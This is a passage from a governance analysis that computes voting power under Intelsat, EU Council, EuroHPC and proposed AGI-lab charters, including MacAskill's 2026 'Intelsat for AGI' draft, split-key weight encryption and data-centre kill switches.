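Applying the clause to the same twelve seats and 1964 weights illustrates what each part of it did, although the real Board of 1973 had more governors and different shares. The cap cuts the American vote from 61 to just under 40 and gives each of the other eleven seats about 1.9 extra votes. This more than doubles the Scandinavian group's weight but adds less than a quarter to Britain's.

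| Two-thirds majority including at least four governors | Power to act | US power to block | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no alternative route | 0.48 | 1 | 0.93 |
| No cap, alternative route | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Cap of 40 per cent, no alternative route | 0.31 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Cap of 40 per cent, alternative route | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The Americans had judged the two methods correctly. The alternative route removes the absolute veto and leaves the power to initiate almost unchanged. The cap halves the power to initiate but does not by itself remove the veto, because 40 per cent is still more than a third. A cap can remove a veto only if the other members can reach the threshold without the largest member. Under a two-thirds rule, the cap must therefore be one third or less.

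Smaller members gained from the combination. Britain's power to block rose from 0.20 under the interim rule at its 12.5 margin to 0.36, and its power to initiate rose from 0.14 to 0.17. The Scandinavian group's power to block rose from 0.03 to 0.14, and its power to initiate from 0.02 to 0.07.

These figures still make the alternative route look weaker than it was. The treaty set a target of about twenty governors, not counting some regional groups. Suppose one governor has 40 per cent of the votes and nineteen others share the rest equally. If they all vote at random, seventeen or more of the nineteen agree in only 191 of 524,288 cases, so the largest member's power to block is 0.999. But when all nineteen agree, the alternative route changes that member's chance of blocking them from certain success to certain failure. Japan's score at the IMF is misleading for a similar reason.

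### Details that kept the route open

A member that loses its veto can still block decisions if it can prevent meetings. The interim committee's quorum was at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member held, so the United States could prevent a meeting by staying away. The permanent Board could meet with all but three of its governors present, regardless of their voting weight, so one governor's boycott could not stop it.

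Procedural questions needed only a simple majority of governors, each with one vote. Under the United Nations text, if governors disagreed over whether a question was procedural, the chairman decided, and two thirds of those present could overrule the decision, again with one vote each. The largest investor therefore could not use its voting weight to classify a question in its own favour.

Seats mattered more once the Board could decide by the number of governors as well as by weighted vote. Five or more small members from one region could claim a governor however little they had invested, up to a limit of five such seats. These governors added very little on the weighted route. On the alternative route, each one's refusal counted as much as Britain's, and the United States could block a proposal if three of them joined it.

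### Votes in practice

Both agreements required members to seek unanimity first. Forethought reports that most decisions under the interim arrangements were unanimous, but it does not say how many votes took place. As at the IMF, the voting rules may still have shaped what members agreed to without a vote.

In Intelsat's early years, the United States had influence beyond its votes. An American recollection of the negotiations, published by COMSAT History, describes Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States" for six years, when COMSAT ran it and it relied on American technology. The permanent agreement ended COMSAT's management, after a transition that lasted until 1979, and allowed regional satellite systems. Forethought counts these changes, along with the cap, as a significant loss of American influence.

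Falling use would have further reduced the United States' power to block decisions. With 40 per cent of the votes, it needed any three partners to block a decision. Below one third, it would also have needed those partners to have enough votes to bring the total above one third. At 25 per cent, for instance, they would have needed more than 8.3 per cent between them. But the United States could still license competitors, a power that no index of Board votes includes. Intelsat's Assembly could issue only recommendations about separate systems, and in 1984 the Reagan administration allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat.

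### Two devices for a lab charter

A joint AI lab could copy Intelsat's margin. It suits a lab in which one state holds most of the votes and will not join without a veto, because that state would still need the support of at least one other member. The margin reduces the power to act modestly, from 0.50 to 0.41 in the Intelsat example. In a lab with more evenly spread votes, the same rule may not give the largest member a veto. Member A of the five-member lab has 40 votes, so a margin of 12.5 would set the deployment threshold at 52.5. The power to act would be 0.44, and A would have no veto because the other four members have 60 votes. A would have a veto only if the margin were above 20.

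Founders who want the safeguard to survive enlargement should probably define the margin as a share of the other members' votes. A requirement of "the largest member plus a third of the rest" would keep its meaning as states join, unlike Intelsat's fixed margin of 12.5 votes.

The alternative route raises the power to act, because it adds winning coalitions and removes none, but the member that held the veto loses power. If copied literally, the "all but three" rule would let any two members of a five-member lab deploy a model, so the number of dissenters has to fit the size of the body. Suppose deployment takes either 67 votes or any four of the five members. The only new winning coalition is B, C, D and E. The lab's power to act rises from 0.25 to 0.28, while A's power to block falls from 1 to 0.78 and its power to initiate falls from 0.33 to 0.30, which gives A and B the same scores.

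A separate halt vote could restore A's absolute veto. If 34 votes can halt a model, A can stop a deployment that the other four members have just approved. To prevent this, the charter would have to let the same four members lift the halt. The founders would then be accepting that a model can run despite the objection of the one state that believes it is dangerous, even if that state has built most of it.

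## European rules: the Council's double majority and shared AI computing

Intelsat's permanent agreement combined votes weighted by investment with a count of governors. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt laws, now uses a similar combination for most of its decisions. The body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers also uses one when it chooses who will build very large AI computing sites. Its voting rules are probably the closest now in force to those of a joint AI lab.

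### The Council under the Nice rule and today

The Treaty of Nice, which governments agreed in 2000 to prepare for a much larger Union, gave each state a fixed number of votes. Once the Union had 27 members, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland had 27 each, and the rest had between 14 and 3. A proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes, or 73.9 per cent. It also needed the support of a majority of the states, and any government could demand a check that the states in favour represented at least 62 per cent of the Union's population. Almost every group of states with at least 255 votes also met these two conditions.

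The Treaty of Lisbon replaced the fixed votes with a double majority from November 2014. A proposal from the European Commission now needs the support of 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

A blocking minority must also include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy have 47 per cent of the population but cannot block a proposal without a fourth state, even one as small as Malta. This rule changes the result in only about two dozen of the 134 million possible ways the states can vote, so it has no visible effect on any power index. Like Intelsat's alternative route, it matters when nearly everyone else agrees.

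Leech calculated in 2002 that the Nice rule would give a 27-member Council a power to act of about 0.02, meaning that a proposal would pass in only about one in fifty of the possible splits between yes and no votes. The table compares this with the present rule, before and after Britain left. The other figures are estimates based on 2024 populations and an approximation of how the smaller states' votes add up, so the last digit may be slightly off.

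| | Nice rule, 27 members | Present rule with the UK, 28 members | Present rule, 27 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Germany: power to block | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Germany: power to initiate | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| Poland: power to block | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Poland: power to initiate | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Malta: power to block | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
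| Malta: power to initiate | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The Council has about six times the power to act that it had under the Treaty of Nice. Germany can block about as well as before and has seven times the power to initiate that it had before. Poland's power to initiate has roughly quadrupled, but its power to block has fallen by almost half. Under Nice, Poland had nearly as many votes as Germany with less than half the population, and the double majority removed that advantage.

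Brexit helped the large states and slightly hurt the smallest ones. Germany and Poland each have a larger share of the remaining population, so the others find it harder to reach 65 per cent without them. Malta lost some power to block because the head count became easier to meet. The threshold of 55 per cent of states, rounded up, fell from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27.

Enlargement will cause more of these rounding effects. If a state as small as Montenegro joins, a proposal will again need 16 of 28 states, and the power to act will fall from 0.13 to about 0.12. If a second state of that size joins, a proposal will still need 16 states, now out of 29, and the power to act will return to about 0.13.

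### What each half of the double majority does

To separate the effects of the head count and the population test, suppose the present Council used only one of them.

| Rule | Power to act | Germany: power to block | Germany: power to initiate | Malta: power to block | Malta: power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 27 states | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 65 per cent of the population | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
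| Both | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.017 |

Malta has about 0.13 per cent of the Union's population. Under a pure population rule, its vote would matter only if the other supporters fell short of 65 per cent by no more than that, which almost never happens. The double majority also requires the support of 15 states, so if exactly 14 others with enough people between them support a proposal, Malta's vote decides the outcome, just as Germany's would if it were the missing state. The 15-state requirement raises Malta's power to block from 0.006 to 0.11.

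The population test also raises Germany's power to block, from 0.21 to 0.80. If only the number of states counted, Germany would have no more power than Malta. But Germany has 18.6 per cent of the EU's population, so under the population test a proposal it opposes needs the support of states with four fifths of the remaining population.

Each test therefore allows a different kind of blocking minority. The 13 smallest states can stop a proposal with less than a tenth of the population, because only 14 states remain. Four states can also stop one if together they have more than 35 per cent of the population.

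The Council has less power to act when both tests apply than when only one does. If the tests were independent, both would be met in about 6 per cent of divisions, the product of 0.35 and 0.18. The true figure is twice that because a coalition of many states usually has a large population too.

A joint AI lab could require a double majority for deployment, and the 2026 proposal for an international AGI project includes a head count among its founding members. The dual of such a rule lets a vote to halt pass on either of two conditions. If deployment required the Council's majority, the matching halt vote would pass with any 13 states, or with any four or more that had over 35 per cent of the population. Small states and large states could each halt a model without the other group's support.

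### Why governments bargained over blocking minorities

According to Leech, governments at Nice cared a great deal about their blocking power, especially when they set the threshold after agreeing on the weights. He quotes David Galloway, who wrote a 2001 book on the treaty and expected the threshold to become a "key institutional battleground" each time new members joined. Galloway thought the result would depend largely on how much blocking power governments felt they needed to be secure in a larger Union.

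Leech plotted each state's power to block against the threshold and found that it rises, but not dramatically, even for the large states. That is fair for the range governments were arguing over. Raising the threshold from 245 votes (71 per cent) to 255 would have increased Germany's power to block from about 0.74 to 0.80 and Malta's from about 0.09 to 0.10, while cutting the power to act from about 0.037 to 0.020. Over a wider range the effect on blocking is large, since at a bare majority Germany's power to block would have been only about 0.3.

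So governments were giving up nearly half of the Council's remaining ability to decide in return for a few points of blocking power each. This looks like a bad trade by one of Coleman's own tests. His 1973 article *Loss of Power*, which Leech summarises, multiplies a member's power inside an institution by the institution's power in the outside world and compares the product with the power the member would have on its own. Germany's power inside the Council, measured by the Penrose–Banzhaf index, is 0.21 today but was only about 0.03 under Nice, because so few proposals could pass.

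The governments' choice makes more sense if passing a law they oppose harms them more than failing to pass one they want. A proposal that passes in the Council binds even the states that voted against it, whereas if it fails, national law usually stays as it is and a government can still act at home. A veto at the IMF appealed to the United States for the same reason.

Governments are also more likely to notice a loss of their own blocking power than a loss of the Council's power to act. Each government can work out which partners it would need to stop a proposal, and can tell its parliament that it defended this ability. When the Council becomes less able to act, the harm is spread across the member states. Even without a vote, a government that could assemble a blocking minority can use that possibility to ask for changes to the text.

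Poland's behaviour fits this account. At a summit in December 2003, Spain and Poland refused to accept a double majority, and the talks on a European constitution broke down. Poland resisted again in 2007 and won a delay. The new rule would not start until 2014, and any state could ask for the Nice rule until March 2017. By the estimates above, Poland resisted the new rule because it would make Poland worse at blocking decisions, even though it would also make Poland better at initiating them.

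### EuroHPC: half the votes and a full veto

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs supercomputers that European states share, and now also oversees the creation of "AI gigafactories", which are very large AI computing sites. Its Governing Board has one representative from the Commission, acting for the Union, and one from each participating state. The statutes the European Union adopted in 2021 list 29 such states: the 27 EU members, Iceland and Norway. Another four could take part if they joined certain EU programmes. Two industry associations are also members but have no votes.

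The Board must try to reach consensus before it votes. The Union always holds 50 per cent of the voting rights and cannot split them. How the states share the other half, and how many of them must agree, depends on the decision:

| Decision | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| General administration, such as admitting members or appointing the director | The Union and at least half of the states' votes, with one vote per state |
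| Planning supercomputers and selecting their hosts; planning AI gigafactories and selecting the consortia that will run them | The Union and 55 per cent of the participating EU states, with 65 per cent of those states' population |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, or its transfer, sale or closure; decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body | 75 per cent of all votes, with the states' half divided according to their contributions to that site |
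| Research, skills and international cooperation | The Union and 55 per cent of all participating states, followed by a second vote under the double majority |

The gigafactory rules come from an amendment that the European Union adopted in January 2026. Under every formula the Union has a veto, either because the text requires its vote or because the states hold only 50 per cent of the votes and would need 75. As with the IMF's special majorities, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

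For the two rules that do not depend on contributions, the 29 listed states give these results:

| | General administration | Gigafactories and new supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Union: power to block | 1 | 1 |
| Union: power to initiate | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Germany: power to block | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Germany: power to initiate | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Malta: power to block | 0.15 | 0.11 |
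| Malta: power to initiate | 0.05 | 0.008 |

On administrative matters, the Union and any 15 of the 29 states form a majority, so every state has the same power. If the other four states also took part, each state's power to block would fall only from 0.15 to 0.14.

The gigafactory rule uses the Council's percentages and adds a veto for the Union. The veto halves the power to act but leaves each state's power to block unchanged, because the Union belongs to every winning coalition. The states' power to initiate falls by more than half. Unlike the Council's rule, this one does not require a blocking minority to include four states, so Germany, France and Italy can stop the selection of a gigafactory consortium without a fourth state.

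On gigafactories, the Union has half of all the votes and a full veto, yet it can turn only 7 per cent of losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them. It has more influence over what the Board discusses than this figure suggests, because the Commission proposes the candidates for executive director, and the director drafts the work programmes on which the Board votes.

Norway has no vote on gigafactory consortia, because only EU states count towards that majority. It votes in the opening stage on research programmes, when 16 of the 29 states must agree. If each state casts the same vote at both stages, Norway's vote matters only when exactly 15 EU states are in favour, those states have enough population, and Iceland is against. This gives Norway a power to block of about 0.06.

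### When votes follow contributions

Under the 75 per cent rule, a decision needs the Union's 50 points and at least 25 of the states' 50, which is half of the states' contributions to the site. Suppose three states have contributed 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the states' money for a gigafactory. The Union and the largest state contributor can pass any decision together, and nothing can pass without both of them. Each has a power to block of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3. The other two states have no power, although they contributed 40 per cent of the states' money.

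If the contributions are 45, 35 and 20 per cent instead, any two of the three states can supply the other half of the majority, so each state has the same power to block, 0.5. A state considering paying for a fifth of a gigafactory should therefore ask whether anyone else is paying for more than half.

A contributor that falls behind on its payments loses its votes until it pays. A state that contributed to a machine under EuroHPC's previous regulation and has since left keeps its vote on that machine.

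Under the European Union's amendment, each state's share of time on a gigafactory is proportional to its financial contribution rather than its voting power, so even a state with no swings can use the time it has paid for. The Board decides the conditions for using the Union's own share by double majority. Some of that share may go, free of charge, to European projects that develop open frontier AI models. EuroHPC would select these projects through an open competition.

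The amendment also requires each gigafactory to have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body can block three things by withholding the prior approval the consortium needs: access agreements with entities from outside the Union that might raise security or strategic concerns, major changes in ownership or financial structure, and a significant change in the site's strategic purpose. The list does not include training or releasing a model, and the consortium otherwise keeps its operational autonomy. A government that wanted to stop a particular training run would have to argue that the run significantly changed the site's strategic purpose, or find authority elsewhere, such as in the site's hosting agreement.

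### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research lab for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The initial funding is more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year over the same period, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

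Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. According to Paperjam's *IA*, each state's exact commitment is still undecided, so nobody can yet calculate votes based on contributions.

No voting rule for EFAI appears to be public. The founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint projects between member states, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. *Decision (EU) 2022/2481 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which created this legal form, has separate articles on a consortium's membership, governance and statutes. Existing consortia give some idea of what to expect. Under the published statutes of the Digital Commons EDIC in Paris, an assembly of members decides whether to wind up the consortium.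 The European Union's text for IMPACTS-EDIC in Athens gives its assembly the same power.

The choice of majority would make a large difference among seven states. The following rules are illustrations, with votes for the states alone:

| Possible rule | Power to act | Germany: power to block | Germany: power to initiate | Luxembourg: power to block | Luxembourg: power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
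| Four of seven states | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Five of seven states | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of their population | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Unanimity | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |

The five-state rule and the double majority give the lab almost the same power to act, but Luxembourg has more than five times as much power to block under the five-state rule as under the double majority. Under the double majority, France, Italy and Poland would each have a power to block of 0.58, although France has almost twice as many people as Poland. Italy and Poland together have only slightly more than the 35 per cent of the population needed to block, so a small change in population could alter these figures.

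Several clauses in EFAI's charter would settle who can block and who can initiate:

- The membership clause would determine whether the private partners have votes. They are providing most of the announced money, so votes in proportion to cash could leave the governments in a minority.
- The clause on the Commission could give it a vote, a veto over whatever the Union pays for, or only a seat. If four of the seven states could decide but the Commission had a general veto, each state's power to block would stay at 0.31, while its power to initiate would fall to 0.10.
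- The voting clause should list which decisions need a special majority and say whether absent members count. Allocating computing time to a project may be more important than approving the annual budget.
- The contribution clause should say whether a state can withdraw its GPU hours during a project. A state that hosts much of the computing could otherwise halt a training run without winning any vote.
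- The publication clause would determine whether each release needs a decision at all. EFAI has promised open science, and if its charter made publication automatic, the members who objected would need a majority to prevent a release. A halt vote after publication could stop the lab's own use of a model, but not the use of copies that others had already downloaded.

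## The 2026 proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

The European Future AI Initiative has yet to publish a voting rule, but a proposal for a larger joint lab specifies its members' vote shares and voting thresholds. Forethought's 2025 paper on Intelsat left these details to later work, and a note of 26 January 2026 supplies them. Forethought lists the note among the articles of the philosopher William MacAskill. He proposes that the United States and eight allies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts can.

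MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and he does not plan to pursue the research further. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong but includes them so that others can test the idea. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant about such a project since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe. Gaps in the drafting therefore count less against the idea than they would in a treaty ready for signature.

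His reasons come from comparing the project with three alternatives. He thinks that, compared with an American government project, it would limit the power of any one country, look more legitimate and share benefits more widely. It could also have a larger lead over competitors, and so more time to pause. Compared with private companies under regulation, it would be more likely to have a monopoly, which would reduce racing. He also considers it more feasible than a UN-led project. His main worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power in one project.

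### Who holds the votes

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes follow equity, which Forethought's note divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
| Countries in good standing | 10 |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23 |

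A country is in good standing if it has not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Companies and individuals can own equity but cannot vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States holds on its own. Its power to block and its power to initiate are therefore both 1, and everyone else's are both 0. MacAskill intends this result. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the note and its companion pieces, explains that other countries are meant to have real influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

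That makes the list of major decisions very important. The draft treaty in the note's appendix names nine:

- which company develops the AGI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs in order to run it
- whether to transfer intellectual property to companies
- whether to refuse a willing new member
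- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement

### Two versions of the deployment rule

The main text of the note requires a major decision to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. MacAskill does not explain the difference, which may be an oversight, but it determines whether the allies have any say over deployment.

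If only the founders vote, as they might before anyone else has bought equity, the United States holds 52 of the 67 points, or 77.6 per cent, and meets the two-thirds requirement alone. Under the draft treaty, it could then deploy a model even if all eight partners objected, and could block any deployment they proposed.

The main text also requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States needs at least five of the other eight. There are 93 ways to choose them, so 93 of the 512 possible divisions pass. The United States has a swing in all 93. Each other founder has a swing when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven founders also vote yes, which happens in 35 cases.

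| | Draft treaty | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| United States: power to block | 1 | 1 |
| United States: power to initiate | 1 | 0.22 |
| Each other founder: power to block | 0 | 0.38 |
| Each other founder: power to initiate | 0 | 0.08 |

Under the main text, any four of the eight allies can stop a deployment. If the eight divide their 15 points equally, those four together hold 7.5 points. The United States keeps the same veto but loses most of its power to initiate, although it still has nearly three times as much of that power as any partner.

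### Two thirds of what?

The two thirds in the draft treaty could refer to the votes that members cast, the votes of all member countries or all of the equity. This makes no difference for ordinary decisions, because the American 52 points are more than half of any of these totals. But it affects whether the United States can make major decisions alone. It can as long as no more than 78 points count, because 52 is two thirds of 78.

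The next table uses the draft treaty's rule without the head count. It assumes that the eight other founders hold 1.875 points each, and that shareholders outside the founding group never vote yes, although their equity counts towards the total.

| Points that count | Points needed | Partners the United States needs | Power to act | US power to initiate | Each other founder's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
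| 67 to 78 | 44.7 to 52 | None | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 85 | 56.7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 60 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 95 | 63.3 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the top row of the table, the United States is a dictator. In the bottom row, the nine founders together have 67 points and need 66.7, so all of them must agree, and each has a veto but almost no power to initiate. The two-thirds threshold and the founders' shares are the same in every row, and only the amount of equity that counts changes. When 90 points count, the draft treaty happens to give the founders exactly the powers they have under the head count.

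The voting total probably excludes the 10 points held by countries that are merely in good standing, because MacAskill's draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case, the total would start at 67 and rise to at most 90 as new member countries bought equity. The United States would keep sole control of major decisions until countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. Points sold to companies would not count toward the total, so if companies bought at least 12, the total would never exceed 78 and the United States would keep sole control.

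The United States could also keep the total below that level by its own vote. Under the draft treaty, refusing a new member is a major decision, so the United States could turn away any country whose purchase would take the total past 78. Amendments are also major decisions, and the United States could pass them alone. MacAskill probably did not want this, since he lists preventing control by a single country among his main aims.

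New members may vote yes. The table compares a vote among the founders alone with two cases that include new members. In the first, one country buys all 23 points. This could be China, which MacAskill would encourage to join. In the second, all the equity carries votes and ten new countries hold 3.3 points each, for a total of 33 that includes the 10 points for countries in good standing.

| Who votes | Rule | Power to act | US power to initiate | Other founder's power to block | Newcomer's power to block |
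|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | Draft treaty | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | n/a |
| | Main text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | n/a |
| One newcomer with 23 points | Draft treaty | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| | Main text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Ten newcomers with 3.3 points each | Draft treaty | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | Main text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Under the main text, the founders' powers hardly change, because the head count almost always determines whether a proposal passes. With a single newcomer, any six founders that include the United States need only 60 points, and they have at least 61.4. A country that paid for 23 points would therefore be powerless, despite having a quarter of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the same country would be the second most powerful member, since it and the United States could win without anyone else. The head count protects the allies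 from being outbid, but it gives China very little reason to join for influence.

The result for the single newcomer depends on the founders splitting their 15 points equally. If the points were instead divided by the size of their economies, the five smallest allies together would have less than the eight points the United States needs, and the newcomer's vote would occasionally matter.

### Who could vote to halt a training run?

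Pausing a training run is not among the nine major decisions. Read literally, the draft treaty makes it an ordinary decision, so the United States could halt a run alone, while the other members could not do so even together. Under the main text, four allies with a combined 7.5 points can block a deployment, but all eight, with 15 points, cannot stop the training that comes before it.

The draft introduces its list of major decisions with the word "include", so a lawyer might argue that a halt also counts as one. This would not help the allies, because a halt would then need two thirds of the votes, which the members cannot reach without the United States. Under the main text, the United States could also no longer order a halt alone, and its power to initiate one would fall from 1 to 0.22. The same would happen if the clause on "when to deploy a model" covered withdrawing one, since withdrawal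 would then need the same two-thirds majority as deployment.

The meaning of "deploy" also matters because MacAskill is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A model could contribute to one without being released to the public, by helping to design its successor inside the project. If "deploy" covers only outside use, the United States could decide on this internal use by ordinary majority.

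The draft also requires a "responsible scaling policy", rules that tie further development to safety measures. Such a policy could automatically trigger a pause when a model shows a dangerous ability, without a new vote. Members would adopt the policy by two thirds of the votes. Somebody would still have to judge whether a model had shown such an ability, and enforcing the policy is a major decision, which the United States can block.

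Outside the project, member countries may train a model with more than 10^27 operations only if the project approves and can check that the model will not meaningfully automate AI research. This approval is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could apparently use its majority to approve an American company's training run while refusing a British one.

### Split keys and kill switches

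MacAskill's note includes two technical safeguards that work like voting rules, although neither appears in the draft treaty. He intends both to protect against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI.

The first concerns model weights. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder part of the key and require two thirds of the founders to unlock them. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. For a threshold of six, the project would set the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and give each founder one other point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and hence the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who pool their parts learn nothing about it.

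Equity has no effect on this rule. Any six of the nine founders can unlock the weights. At least six agree in 130 of the 512 possible divisions, and each founder has a swing in 56 of those. Every founder, including the United States, therefore has a power to block of 0.43 and a power to initiate of 0.15. If each new deployment required the founders to unlock the weights, the split keys would restore the head count that the draft treaty leaves out. They would also limit some ordinary decisions, such as continuing to train a stored model.

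The United States has no veto over the keys, since 37 of the 130 coalitions that can unlock the weights do not include it. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, so six allies with a copy of the encrypted weights could in principle run the model themselves. A safeguard against the United States seizing the model would therefore make it possible for allies to seize it.

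A founder's power to block may also end once the others have unlocked the model. The computers running it need usable weights, and whoever controls those computers might copy the weights. The power to block would last only if the hardware kept the weights sealed during use and required new consent each time.

The second safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, to which the leaders of all the founding members would have access. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader can use them alone. The possibilities differ as much as Coleman's fire alarm differs from unanimity:

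| Founders needed to shut down | Power to act | Each founder's power to initiate a shutdown | Each founder's power to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

If one founder alone can use the switches to halt a deployment or training run, the allies have all the power to halt that the voting rules deny them. But each deployment or training run would then continue only as long as none of the nine governments chose to stop it. Deployment would in effect require unanimity, and the project's power to act on deployments would fall from 0.18 to 0.002. Despite its voting majority, the United States would need the continued consent of every ally, including New Zealand.

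Governments would probably use such a switch less freely than a vote. Shutting down the data centres would damage a founder's investment and anger its closest allies. A treaty could also make it lawful to use the switch only in response to an attempted seizure, though the switch would work whatever the reason for using it. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, where engineers might be able to disconnect the switch.

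*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more precise version. Each of M countries receives a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while at least N messages arrive. The choice of N gives the countries what Bostrom calls "fractional veto power". In his example, no country can stop the computers alone, but any two thirds of the countries can. With nine founders, N would be 4, because if six stop sending messages, only three arrive. Each founder's power to initiate a shutdown would then be only 0.15. If N were 6, any four founders could stop the computers, and each founder's power to initiate a shutdown would be 0.43.

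Under Bostrom's scheme, a country that fails to send its message has in effect voted to halt the project, whereas an IMF member that stays away from a vote on quotas has in effect voted against changing them. Halting by default is safer if a government has been cut off or coerced, but it also means that a technical fault in a few capitals could stop the project by accident.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. If ownership followed location, the eight allies could together destroy half the computing power. A training run that fitted on the American half would continue, so the allies could slow the project but perhaps not halt it.

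### Feasibility, speed and limits on one state

MacAskill's strongest argument for the American majority is that the United States would not join without one. The United States dominates AI development, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project also involves American control. In return for limits on its power, it would share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Allies that are essential to chip production could also threaten to withhold equipment.

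The record of other organisations partly supports him. Forethought's survey of voting structures tentatively judges weighted voting to be feasible among Western allies. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3 and 1 per cent of the votes, while the International Seabed Authority rejected weighted voting and the United States has not joined it. But the survey also includes ITER, the large international fusion project, which the United States joined even though the European Union has 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10. Fusion research has far less immediate strategic value than AGI, however, so ITER shows only that the United States does not require a majority in every kind of project.

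The proposal allows quick decisions on everything except major matters. A single government can settle budgets, hiring and training schedules. But deployment is likely to come up with each new model, and under the main text six governments would have to agree each time unless they had approved a whole class of models in advance.

The two versions of the proposal differ on the third aim, which is to limit the power of any one state. The main text prevents the United States from deploying a model alone, but the draft treaty does not, at least until other countries have bought a good deal of equity. Under both, the United States controls training and can block any vote to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that control by several governments reduces the risk of autocracy, because the others can oppose one that becomes more authoritarian. If that government were the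 American one, its partners could refuse deployments, but during training they would have only the keys and the switches.

The same companion piece points out that a project's governing board would probably also have the power to make the final decision when the AI's constitution gives unclear guidance. The draft treaty makes limits on that constitution a major decision but does not mention interpreting it. If interpretation is an ordinary decision, the United States could settle many of the hard cases alone.

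*AGI and World Government* also recommends fixed, weighted votes. Fixed votes would prevent a country from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and weights would prevent small countries from having far more votes per person than large ones. The 2026 proposal follows this advice only in part. Its voting shares change as countries buy equity, and the allies get their influence from its head count, which gives New Zealand the same weight as the United States.

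### Other proposals for joint labs

Few other plans go into enough detail for a calculation. Bostrom offers a partial rule for a different kind of body, a publicly traded company open to investors from around the world. He suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, to illustrate how profits and control can be separated. If one share in every thousand has 1,000 votes and the other 999 have one vote each, whoever owns all the high-vote shares has a majority with 0.1 per cent of the equity. Bostrom also mentions a possible 20 per cent cap on the shares held by investors from any one country. The cap would have to apply to votes as well as shares to limit a country's power.

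Bostrom would leave the host government free to prohibit unsafe products or stop development by law, whatever the shareholders decided. A company based in the United States would therefore need both its own approval and the government's consent to proceed. Bostrom does not specify what majority deployment would require.

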